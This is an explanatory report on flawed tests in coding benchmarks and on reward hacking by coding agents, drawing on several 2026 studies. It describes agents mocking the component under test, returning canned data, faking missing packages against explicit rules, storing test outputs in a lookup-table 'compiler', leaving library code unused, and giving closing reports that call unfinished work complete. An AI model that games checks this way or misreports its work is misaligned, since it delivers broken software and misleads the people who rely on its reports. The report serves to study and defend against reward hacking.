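R2E-Gym builds tasks from real changes to software projects, which often allow several valid implementations. Open-SWE-Traces is a newer collection from NVIDIA. Rajan describes its 2.3% as a lower bound. The figure would rise to 4.4% if eight cases that only one reviewing model considered wrong were all wrong.

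Many of the wrong fixes were partial implementations. One SWE-smith patch repaired a registry of lexers, which split source code into meaningful pieces, but the registry then loaded only 400 of 589. Another left out the security checks on a login service. In R2E-Gym, a patch sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website even when the user had switched that option off. In two of the nine Open-SWE-Traces cases, the original developers had combined the fix with unrelated changes and the tests checked only the unrelated changes, so a patch could ignore the issue entirely and still earn full reward.

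### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail code that does everything the task asks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any flawed tasks outside the audit.

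In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not. One task for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was to show type information in diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that used a different name failed before any test could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked extra features. One SymPy task described a single bug in a function for modular roots, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

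In training, such tests lower q, the pass rate of honest attempts, and so make stubs relatively more attractive.

OpenAI also found that models had memorised some reference solutions. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for a Django task about login queries. Rajan stopped counting this task and two others as hackable because the attacker had passed only with the reference fix. Rajan mentions that memorisation may explain why attackers return the reference fix without being shown it.

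OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The reviewers looked for tests that reject correct code as well as tests that accept incorrect code. Engineers chose low-coverage tests, which can accept incomplete fixes, as the most common problem for 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%.

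### After the repairs

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro then repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the review. In 141 of those 480 tasks, the main problem was that the tests required something the instructions did not state. Insufficient tests were the main problem in only 34. In one of the 34, the agent had to add a cache to Flipt, a feature-management program. The tests covered only what happened when an operation failed, so they accepted a `getJSON` function that always returned false and a `setJSON` function that did nothing.

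The engineers did not write new tests, so they removed 33 of these 34 tasks and added one check to the other. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 of the remaining 642 tasks and found 23 hackable. Another 35 had passing patches that the probes could not classify. One task asked for a security option that blocks untrusted command-line arguments, and the attacker's version rejected only the two arguments that appeared in the tests. A patch for a search-query converter contained a table of the 16 tested queries and their answers.

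The review methods help explain why so many weak tests survived. In one audit, a model compared the instructions, tests and reference solution without running any code. In the other, a model studied failed attempts, which can reveal tests that reject correct code but not wrong code that passed. Rajan's attacker searched directly for wrong code that would pass, once with access to the tests and once without.

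The same kind of attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark with new tasks and hand-written tests. One task asked for code that converts an index of shapes into a form that can be stored and read back. The attacker's code kept the original index in memory and returned it when asked, so it worked only until the program closed. The attacks also succeeded on 2 of 62 general tasks and 1 of 67 scientific tasks in two recent versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Those three attacks succeeded only after the attacker had read the grading code.

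### How often ordinary submissions are wrong

Models that are trying to do a task may never submit the patches an attacker would find. Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing submissions from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. An agent split each task description into separate requirements, looked for any that the submission might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted against the submission only if the reference solution passed it and the submission failed. A second agent, without relying on the reference solution, then confirmed that the task description required the tested behaviour.

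| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) |
| SWE-bench Pro, before the repair | 751 | 219 (29.2%) |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) |

DeepSWE accounts for four-fifths of the refutations, and without it the overall rate would be 18.6%. SWE-bench Verified has the lowest rate, although Sonnet 5.5 could hack more than half of the tasks Rajan sampled from it. Weak tests matter less if most models solve the task properly, and memorised fixes may also have kept the rate low.

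Some of the refuted code was clearly written to satisfy a test. In one DeepSWE task, a program had to save compressed snapshots, and the test checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. The model cut the end off the file to make it smaller, which made it impossible to decompress. Other errors were easier to make by accident. A task for HTTPX, a Python library for web requests, asked for a new cookie store. One model's code imported cookies from an older store but lost the setting that restricts a cookie to encrypted connections. The official tests checked imports and encrypted-only cookies separately, but never imported an encrypted-only cookie. Yao and colleagues refuted 24 of the 42 passing submissions for this task.

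Yao and colleagues tried not to blame a model for an unclear description. If a requirement was only implied and most models had missed it, they counted it as a fault in the description. For example, a monitoring program had to report a counter after a service recovered. The reference reset the counter to zero before reporting it, while all seven audited submissions reported the two successful checks that had led to the recovery. The description did not specify which value to report. They acknowledge that their rule could excuse real omissions, because models trained on test results are not rewarded for behaviour that the tests ignore.

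Rajan also audited ordinary DeepSWE submissions and reached a very different figure: only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, or 0.9%, were confirmed wrong fixes. The audits covered different models and benchmark versions, but their early results were similar. In Rajan's probes, 542 patches, or 40.3%, gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions.

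Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how the two studies treated such differences. Rajan had two models independently judge whether each patch was wrong, and both classified 47 as wrong. A stricter review then confirmed 12, found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Yao and colleagues counted a submission as wrong if it violated a single requirement, however small the practical effect. Their 43.5% is closer to the share of submissions that miss some part of the specification, while Rajan's 0.9% is the share that several models agreed was wrong enough to count as a failed fix.

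Both numbers are uncertain. Rajan wrote new tests for the 12 wrong patches and ran them on all 437 passing submissions for the same eight tasks. The new tests rejected 31, including 19 that no model had reviewed. Yao and colleagues also tried saving work by reusing tests across submissions, and this method rejected 64% of the passing DeepSWE submissions. Their full audit had refuted only about half of those.

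Rajan found that 4 of 142 passes on a Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard were wrong. Most of the tasks had tests that checked few of the requirements, so this rate may not apply to the rest of the benchmark.

### Why better tests are hard to write

Having a model write the missing tests can introduce new errors. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests to reject the known wrong patches for eight of the hackable SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution, so adding them would have made the benchmark reject correct code. One of these tests expected a function that encodes HTML symbols to decode them.

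A model was also unreliable at judging whether a new test worked. Across four versions of the experiment, Rajan was able to run the tests behind 61 of the model's verdicts that a test would block a wrong patch. Thirty of these verdicts were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference, and in 16 it passed on both the reference and the wrong patch. In the version that did not first check tests against the reference, the model reported that seven of the eight tasks had been repaired, but only one had.

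Later repairs went better because Rajan accepted a test only after running it on both patches. This produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that a larger search found in the SWE-smith data, and for all 23 hackable tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Each test is guaranteed to reject the wrong patch it was written for, but other wrong patches may still pass.

Anticipating errors is much harder before seeing any wrong code. Yao and colleagues had an agent write extra tests after reading only the task description, the existing tests and the reference solution. Across three benchmarks, those tests caught 13.4% of the submissions that the full audit refuted. Adding tests based on a few submissions per task raised the figure to 72.4%.

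Terminal-Bench-Science grades the results of scientific tasks, such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. An agent with up to an hour per task failed to cheat on any of the 61 tasks it finished. To look for weaknesses without an attacker, Rajan then corrupted correct results from 40 tasks, for example by adding noise, shuffling rows or multiplying every value, and submitted the 780 altered results to the graders.

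Five graders accepted results that were clearly wrong, although no attack had defeated any of them. One grader checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations of the best solutions had been replaced with "not a number". Rajan fixed four of the five. The fifth still accepts a map whose values are all 34% too high, and fixing it requires a specialist to decide how much error the method should allow.

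## What happens when an agent mocks the component it was asked to build?

A test that mocks the component under test checks only the mock, so it passes no matter what the component contains. Whether this earns an agent any reward depends on where it puts the stand-in and which tests the grader runs. An agent can put one in its own tests, in the program's working code, or in place of a package the program imports. Researchers have repeatedly seen agents fake data and packages, but there is little direct evidence that training taught them to do it.

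### A test that checks its own mock

Suppose an agent has not started on the list function and leaves Python's usual marker for missing code:

```python
def distinct_sorted(xs):
    raise NotImplementedError
```

It then writes this test, which passes:

```python
def test_distinct_sorted():
    with patch("lists.distinct_sorted", return_value=[1, 2]):
        assert lists.distinct_sorted([2, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]
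```

`patch` replaces the function with a mock, so the line that raises the error never runs. An assertion that the function was called exactly once would also pass, because the test itself makes that call.

The test does check that the function exists, because by default `patch` raises an error if it can't find the name. The test therefore fails before the agent adds the empty function and passes afterwards, so it would satisfy the before-and-after check that the Qwen Team apply to test scripts.

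### Telling a collaborator from the component

Most mocks replace something the component uses, often called a collaborator. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment service. Its `charge` method asks a bank to authorise a payment and retries if the request times out, making up to three attempts in total. A tester can't make a real bank time out on demand, so the test uses a mock bank client that times out on the first call and approves the payment on the second.

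The test runs the real `charge` method and checks that it reports success after exactly two calls to the bank. A faulty version that calls the bank a third time after the approval also reports success, so only the call count exposes the error.

Ning and colleagues cite earlier research in which 83% of tests with mocks replaced dependencies that were hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. Mocks also avoid the cost of paid calls and make results repeatable when a dependency behaves randomly.

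The component is whatever the task asks the agent to build, and a collaborator is anything else it calls. A workable rule is that a test may replace collaborators as long as the component's real code produces the result or makes the calls that the test checks. If the test still passes with the component's body emptied out, it has not tested the component. Mocking the bank client is therefore fine when the task is to write `charge`, but it makes the test worthless when the task is to write the bank client.

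A mock of a real dependency can still mislead if it behaves differently from that dependency. Ning and colleagues removed the mocks from test suites in 165 Java and Python tasks and had three coding agents write new ones without access to the dependencies' code. Nearly all the suites the agents finished in time passed. In Python, however, only 54% of the agents' stubbed responses matched those in the reference tests, and the agents reproduced only 46% of the reference responses. Some of the differences may be harmless, since more than one response can exercise the same code.

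### Mocks in the agent's own tests

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how agents are usually trained on real software projects. The reward depends on hidden tests run on the agent's final code, and the agent's own tests don't count. The hidden tests call the real `distinct_sorted`, which raises an error, so the attempt gets no reward.

Bad tests could still become more common under this arrangement. Training reinforces all the choices in a successful attempt, so when an agent writes a correct function and a worthless test, training reinforces both.

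Mocking the component directly increases the reward if the reward depends on the agent's own tests passing. It can also increase the reward if the tests must reach a coverage threshold. Suppose a project contains the two-line `distinct_sorted` above and a finished 18-line function that calls it to print a report. A test of the report that patches `distinct_sorted` can run all 18 lines. Python also runs the `def` line of `distinct_sorted` when it loads the file, so coverage is 19 of 20 lines, or 95%, although one of the two functions doesn't work. A threshold applied to each function separately would catch the problem, since `distinct_sorted` has only 50% coverage.

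The largest study of mocks in agents' tests is *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, by Hora and Robbes. They selected 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that contained configuration files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor, and examined the commits from 2025. They attributed a commit to an agent if its author or co-author field named a known coding agent. They checked 500 of the agent commits by hand, and all were correctly classified.

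The researchers identified test files by their names and folders. A commit counted as adding a mock if it introduced a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub", "fake" or "spy", or used certain patching commands. They checked 100 of these commits, and 94 did add a mock.

| | Agents | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Commits that change tests | 11,035 (23%) | 158,326 (13%) |
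| Test commits that add mocks | 3,934 (36%) | 40,966 (26%) |

Part of the gap comes from differences between projects. In the 179 projects where agents were most active, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else. In 282 projects with less agent activity, the shares were 27% and 24%, a difference that Hora and Robbes call negligible. The comparison group may also include agents' work, because a developer can commit an agent's code without crediting it.

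The study by Hora and Robbes does not show that agents replaced the components they were supposed to test. One example, from the machine-learning toolkit MLflow, calls the real function `mlflow.genai.evaluate` and mocks a different function, `mlflow.evaluate`, which is an ordinary way to handle a collaborator in a test. Project policy also affects how often agents use mocks. The home-automation project Home Assistant instructs agents to mock external services, and 61 of the agents' 87 test commits there added mocks. Hora and Robbes left the quality of the mocks to future work, and their data don't cover how developers trained the agents or what behavior they rewarded.

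### Canned data in the working code

A stand-in can also go into the program itself. Suppose the task is to read a customer's recent orders from a database, and the agent writes this:

```python
class OrderStore:
    def recent(self, customer_id):
        return [{"id": 1, "total": 20.0}]
```

The grader's tests run the mocked component, so it can earn reward directly. If it returns a canned reply, it passes a test that checks only for a list of orders with an `id` and a `total`, but fails one that saves an order for 35.50 and then expects to get it back. If the grader replaces the database with a mock, the canned reply can still pass unless the test also checks that the program called the database.

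In *FullStack-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference it makes to check the database logs. They had coding agents build websites from 101 descriptions. The agents' instructions banned hard-coded and mock data in the pages that users see, and required every data operation to use a real database. A separate judge agent then sent requests to each site's backend, the part that stores and processes data, and decided from the replies whether each feature worked. The researchers scored the sites a second time, counting a success only if the database logs showed the necessary activity.

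| Agent | Backend tests passed | Passed with real database use |
|---|---|---|
| WebGen-Agent | 67.2% | 39.6% |
| OpenHands | 64.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-Code | 59.3% | 25.8% |
| FullStack-Dev | 83.4% | 77.8% |

All four agents used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, released in July 2025. Qwen-Code lost more than half of its apparent successes, while FullStack-Dev, which Lu and colleagues designed, lost only about one in fifteen. FullStack-Dev plans the data flow in advance and has a tool for testing the backend, so the software around the model had a large effect on how often the model's sites worked without the database.

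A site that kept records in memory would also fail the check, so not every lost success involved canned data. But Lu and colleagues report that the other agents often used mock data as the backend. In a sample of backend failures that they inspected by hand, 34.3% were plausible replies from code that never read from or wrote to the database, and another 33.3% were features that the agent had not implemented at all. A grader that checked only the replies would reject most of the missing features but accept many of the fake ones.

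### A fake package under a real name

An agent can also fake a package that the program and its tests import, without changing either. Python searches a list of folders in order and loads the first package with a matching name. If the agent creates a package called `claimschema`, `import claimschema` loads the agent's code, and the substitution isn't visible in the test file.

Whether a fake component earns reward depends on which files the grader keeps. The fake will load if the grader runs the tests in the environment the agent left behind. Applying only the agent's patch to a fresh copy, with the real package installed, discards any fake that the agent installed outside the project. Python can still load a fake inside the project folder instead of the real package, because the common command `python -m pytest` makes it search the current folder first.

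Matter's experiments provide the clearest documented cases. Agents had to set up projects that needed unobtainable packages, and two published setup systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, reported success in most of these runs. Repo2Run's readiness check only loads the test files and lists the tests, so it can accept a package whose functions do nothing.

In another case, Matter took an existing project, NoneBot2, and added a test that checked a signature made with a secret key that was not in the project. The agent searched for the key and tried to guess it, then invented one, wrote a package that returned the invented key, and changed the signature that the test expected. When Matter removed components from three other projects but left the correct code available in public sources, the same agent recovered the real code each time.

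Telling the agent not to fake a missing package helped only partly. Matter added a rule to SetupX's instructions that prohibited writing, stubbing or mocking a missing package and told the agent to report the problem instead. Agents still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. One mentioned the rule, created the package anyway and described it as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

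Matter then built a simpler agent and tried other measures, with 16 runs per model for each:

| What Matter added | Faked by Qwen3.5-Plus | Faked by GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 5 |
| The same, plus a rule against replacing packages | 2 | 0 |
| The tool, a direct order to stop and explain, and an automatic end to the run after a report | 0 | 0 |

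The last combination had no effect when Matter first added it to Repo2Run, and all 16 runs still ended with a fake package that passed the tests. Repo2Run normally reads the agent's commands from its text replies. When Matter switched every action, including reporting, to the structured tool calls that the simpler agent used, 13 runs still ended that way. The number fell to zero only when Matter also replaced Repo2Run's instructions, which strongly emphasised passing the tests, and removed a reminder of this goal at every step. Matter made those two changes together, so either could be responsible. The experiments with these measures used only two impossible projects, and Matter tested finished models without training them.

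### Did training teach models to do this?

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 more often describe related behaviour. Anthropic (2025) included tests for reward hacking in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A passage that Taucher (2025) quoted in an online discussion gives two examples of reward hacking: writing the expected answers into the code, and writing solutions too narrow to work beyond the tests. According to the passage, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to take such shortcuts.

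In a closer case, from Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model sometimes entered placeholder data into what appeared to be production systems, according to the summary *Reward Hacking*. This could equally mean false records in a live database or canned replies in code. The news site Forkast reports an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, in which the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when that work had not been done. The model falsely reported finished work, but it didn't create a stand-in for a component.

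There is less evidence from training. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes reward hacking during reinforcement learning on software tasks, but the models mainly retrieved the real fix from the project's history or copied working code from elsewhere on the machine, both of which produced functioning components.

For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader, including one it calls "mock functionality replacement". During reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless instructed to look for exploits. Many of the apparent exploits were honest but faulty programs that had passed weak tests.

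EleutherAI then trained models to imitate 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to replace functionality with mocks only after this training, although none of the examples demonstrated that exploit.

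## What does code built only for the tested behaviour look like in a large project?

In a large project, code written only to pass the tests often has tested features that work individually but fail when a user combines them with others. In other cases, the tested behaviour works in a demonstration app, but the library that the task asked for is unused or doesn't exist. Obvious stubs are rare. *SpecBench* and *Building to the Test*, two studies from 2026, document both patterns, but neither can fully distinguish agents that took a shortcut from agents that couldn't do better.

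### Features that work one at a time

The reference implementations for the 30 tasks in *SpecBench* range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. An average task has 59 visible tests, which check single features, and 93 held-out tests, which mostly check features in combination. Zhao and colleagues tested three coding agents on the tasks: Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode running several other models. The agents could run the visible tests and revise their code repeatedly, and they ended up passing nearly all the visible tests.

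One task is to build a database that answers queries in the SQL language. A typical query of the kind in the held-out suite might ask which departments have more than five employees:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

`JOIN` matches each employee to a department, `GROUP BY` groups the matched rows by department name, and `HAVING` keeps the groups with more than five rows. To run the query, the database has to keep track of the columns from both tables in each joined row.

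Agents often wrote a separate handler for each of these keywords, with no shared record of which columns and tables were available. Every handler passed its own visible tests. In one program, the `GROUP BY` handler could not find columns that came from the joined table, so queries like this one failed. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so 35% is about four of them.

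On a C compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. When its own "compiler" received one of those programs, it looked up the output in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the generated programs into categories and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Features that failed to connect and mistakes in unusual cases were much more common, especially among weaker models.

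### Larger projects, larger gaps

Zhao and colleagues also found that the largest gaps grew with the size of the reference implementation. The 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

They explain that the number of connections between features grows faster than the number of features. Five features form 10 pairs, and ten features form 45. A suite that tests one feature at a time checks none of these pairs, however many features it covers.

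Code size is still a poor predictor of the gap, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The benchmark's design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. On average, tasks over 25,000 lines have nine times as much code as tasks under 10,000 lines, but almost the same number of visible tests (54 and 53). That is about 840 lines of code per visible test on the long tasks, compared with 96 on the short ones. Most of the short tasks also use Python, while the long ones use C or Go. Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from having fewer tests per line of code or from a more demanding language.

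Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Strong and weak models did about equally well on the visible tests and differed almost entirely on the held-out ones. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and if the trend holds, their gaps on these 30 tasks should be smaller.

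### More attempts and more tests

A gap might simply mean that the agent needed more time. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having an outer program ask the agent for improvements again and again. They tried three ways of choosing which version to improve next:

- Linear always continues from the latest version.
- Autoresearch follows a single line of versions too, but keeps the one with the best visible score.
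- AIDE explores several branches and develops the version with the best visible score.

None of the three methods closed the gap. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with each. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, and OpenCode had its largest with AIDE. As the search went on, the typical gap grew under AIDE and Linear and stayed roughly level under Autoresearch. The most severe gaps persisted throughout and often grew.

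An AIDE search produced the lookup-table compiler. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE selected the lookup table instead because it passed more of the visible tests, at 97%.

But a growing gap doesn't always mean the code is getting worse. A program that fails every test in both suites has a gap of zero, and Codex's rough but real compiler had a gap of only 10 points. Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision in a separate project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Its gap of 14.5 points was larger than the rough compiler's, although it did far better on both suites.

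Claude's C Compiler also fell short, but for a different reason than the database did. It passed more than 97% of the tests that combined valid language features. Most of its failures came from programs that a compiler should reject, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. Its developers had relied on a suite of more than 900 valid C programs, which couldn't show whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

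In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the held-out suite unchanged. Results varied by task. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. Each held-out test for that task is worth about nine points, so the improvement is roughly three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others.

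Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no reason to. They suggest that the compiler got worse because its parts depend heavily on one another and the agent struggled to satisfy many conflicting demands at once.

### A working demo and an unused library

In *SpecBench*, the tests run the program that the agent was asked to build. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied a task where this was not guaranteed. Agents had to take a React data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, and rebuild it in Angular, another web framework. The original code, about 5,800 lines, served as the specification.

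The task was to build a library that other developers could import into their own apps. The instructions required reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos". A library of interface components is visible only when an app uses it, so the 222 tests opened a demo app in a browser and clicked, typed and dragged. These tests check the library's sorting code only if the demo imports it, so an agent that writes a second copy of that code inside the demo can pass them without using the library.

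Ma and colleagues used GitHub Copilot's command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model made three attempts under each of three conditions:

- With no test access, the agent decided for itself how to check its work.
- With access and a caution, the agent could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".
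- With access and no caution, the instructions omitted that phrase and some of the guidance on how to work.

After each of the 18 runs, the researchers examined four parts of the library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They classed a part as dead if the library contained code for it but the demo used its own copy. They classed a part as absent if the library had no code to track its state, such as which rows were selected. Each row of the table covers three runs, and therefore 12 parts.

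| Model | Test access | Tests passed, out of 222 | Parts dead or absent, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With a caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No caution | 222, 222, 222 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With a caution | 221, 222, 161 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | No caution | 222, 221, 221 | 10 |

When the agents had test access, two of Claude's six runs and five of GPT-5.5's six left at least one part dead or absent. In total, 12 parts were dead and eight were absent. A perfect score did not rule this out, since Claude got 222 both with a library that the demo used throughout and with one that was mostly dead or absent.

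In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent submitted only a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library. Its closing message still listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among the finished work. In another run, the agent wrote early on that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

In the one exception among GPT-5.5's runs with test access, which scored 161, the agent looked at the help text for the test command but never ran the tests. It finished in about nine minutes with a real library, no demo, and a score similar to the runs without access. Ma and colleagues infer that agents neglect the library when they work from the test results, and that access to the tests isn't enough to cause this. That inference depends heavily on one short run.

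Test access also affected work that the tests didn't cover. Without access, Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of its own unit tests for each library and included the configuration file needed to publish it. Claude did neither in its six runs with access, including the four in which the demo used the library properly.

The libraries written without test access were real but incomplete, and failed between 33 and 74 of the browser tests. The agents had checked them only with unit tests, which did not exercise clicking, dragging and other interactive behaviour. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser and decided against it. Some agents do make this kind of check. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) logged whether agents ran the demo script of the software they had just written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% of trials and Gemini Flash in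 none.

The zeros in the rows without test access partly reflect how those libraries were tested. Those agents didn't supply a demo that the browser tests could run, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each library and made it call the library's code, which meant that no part could count as dead. One part could arguably have counted as absent, because a Claude library had no code of its own for arrow-key navigation and the researchers' demo supplied the markup that the tests relied on. The 20 dead or absent parts among the 48 in runs with test access are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on this comparison.

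### Disabling the library

Ma and colleagues confirmed their classification by disabling library code and rerunning the tests. For column resizing, for example, they replaced the body of the function that sets a column's width, so that it did nothing:

```typescript
setColumnWidth(columnId, width) {
  return;
}
```

Some resizing tests should now fail if the demo depends on the library, but all of them should still pass if the demo has its own copy. This is a simple check similar to mutation testing.

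The researchers disabled the resizing code in a GPT-5.5 run where that feature was dead, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same in a Claude run whose demo used the library, the number of passing tests fell from 29 to 17. They repeated the check on all 12 dead parts, and no test result changed. The eight absent parts had no code to disable. The researchers also disabled keyboard navigation in two runs where the demo used the library, and the number of passing tests fell from 34 to 19 in one and 27 in the other.

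This check shows which code produced the tested behaviour, but not why the agent put it there. Ma and colleagues see evidence for two explanations. The agents' working notes refer repeatedly to what the tests can observe, which suggests that they knowingly wrote code to pass the tests. But their closing messages describe the libraries as complete, as if the agents didn't realise what was missing. Ma and colleagues do not call the behaviour reward hacking, arguing that the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them.

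### Three strings on a page

The agents in these studies had a full specification. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a case where an agent had to work mostly from the test. Fawcett's tool records how an existing web app behaves and turns the recording into a specification and a set of tests. A new agent then rebuilds the app without seeing the original code.

One of the apps was a small to-do list by an outside developer. The tool had captured the text on the page without typing or clicking anything, so the only visible test checked that three fixed strings appeared. The agent built a static page containing those strings. The page passed the test, although it had no working list and no way to add an item.

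In the same run, the agent wrote a full set of server functions for reading, creating, changing and deleting to-dos, which the visible test did not require, so it wasn't doing the least work possible overall. Since it had never seen the original page in use, it may not have known that the page should be interactive. Fawcett blames the test for checking too little and compares the outcome to an agent following a flawed instruction.

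An agent working from a recording can also treat an accidental detail as a requirement. In another of Fawcett's experiments, a screenshot showed an animated counter partway through its count, at "104+". The agent wrote "104+" into the page as permanent text, with no code for counting.

The to-do case comes from a single run with a weaker model. Fawcett later corrected or withdrew several other claims in the report, including that the tool mechanically enforced its rules, but did not revise this finding.

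### What a held-out gap can prove

A gap between visible and held-out scores shows that the visible score overstates how well the program works. An agent that tries its best and falls short will produce a gap, as will one that games the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as a sign of gaming, because a fully correct program would pass both suites. But they also describe the disconnected database handlers as a natural result of working on one feature at a time, and acknowledge that some combinations are hard to build.

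That gap could be large even if an agent takes no shortcuts. Suppose it keeps fixing its code until every visible test passes, and each untested interaction between features works with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A held-out test that relies on n interactions then passes with probability 0.9ⁿ. This is 73% for three interactions and 35% for ten, the same held-out score as the database.

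Direct evidence shows that agents lose track of large projects. *RepoZero* (2026) reports that agents building entire projects failed some of the tests they had been given as examples, mainly because they forgot requirements during long runs. An agent gains nothing by failing a test it can see, so these failures point to limited ability. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, gave ten agents 73 tasks in which a feature grew over 2 to 10 stages. After making an error at one stage, agents overlooked it in later stages about 95% of the time, and the tests they wrote for themselves rarely covered earlier stages. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) reports that when agents rewrote existing programs, their own tests similarly missed several absent or incomplete features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

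Instructions can also create a gap between visible and held-out test results. Fawcett told an agent to rebuild an online shop by writing only the code that a failing visible test called for. The resulting code passed all 20 visible tests and none of the 12 held-out ones, a gap of 100 percentage points. Six of the held-out tests failed because the agent had not built the relevant file, and the other six because a file lacked a function being tested. Fawcett counted the run as a success because the agent had done exactly what it was told.

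A small gap does not prove that the work is sound, either. More browser tests of the same kind would not have exposed the dead libraries in Ma and colleagues' study, because the demos worked. Held-out tests can also leak. In one series of Fawcett's runs, the agents could run the held-out test themselves, and its error message printed the text that the page was supposed to contain. In seven of the nine valid runs, the agent ran the test at least five times and passed. In the other two, the agent ran it once, as instructed, and failed.

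The two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish a shortcut from a lack of ability. One way to get more evidence is to change what the agent can see. Zhao and colleagues' agents closed most of the database gap once the visible suite included combinations, so most of that gap probably wasn't due to a lack of ability. The compiler's gap grew under the same treatment, which fits a lack of ability better.

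The runs in *Building to the Test* allow a similar comparison. In four of its six runs with test access, Claude produced both a perfect score and a library that the demo used throughout. GPT-5.5 never did both, and it scored 161 the one time it delivered a working library with test access. GPT-5.5 may have been unable to get every behaviour working through a library and so put the code where it was easier to get right. That would not explain its inaccurate closing messages.

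The code itself is often more revealing. A 2,900-line table of stored answers is hard to explain as a failed attempt at a compiler, whereas a `GROUP BY` handler that can't find a column looks like an ordinary bug. For their experiments on programming problems, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Countdown-Code* that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not enough to establish reward hacking. They count a solution as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them.

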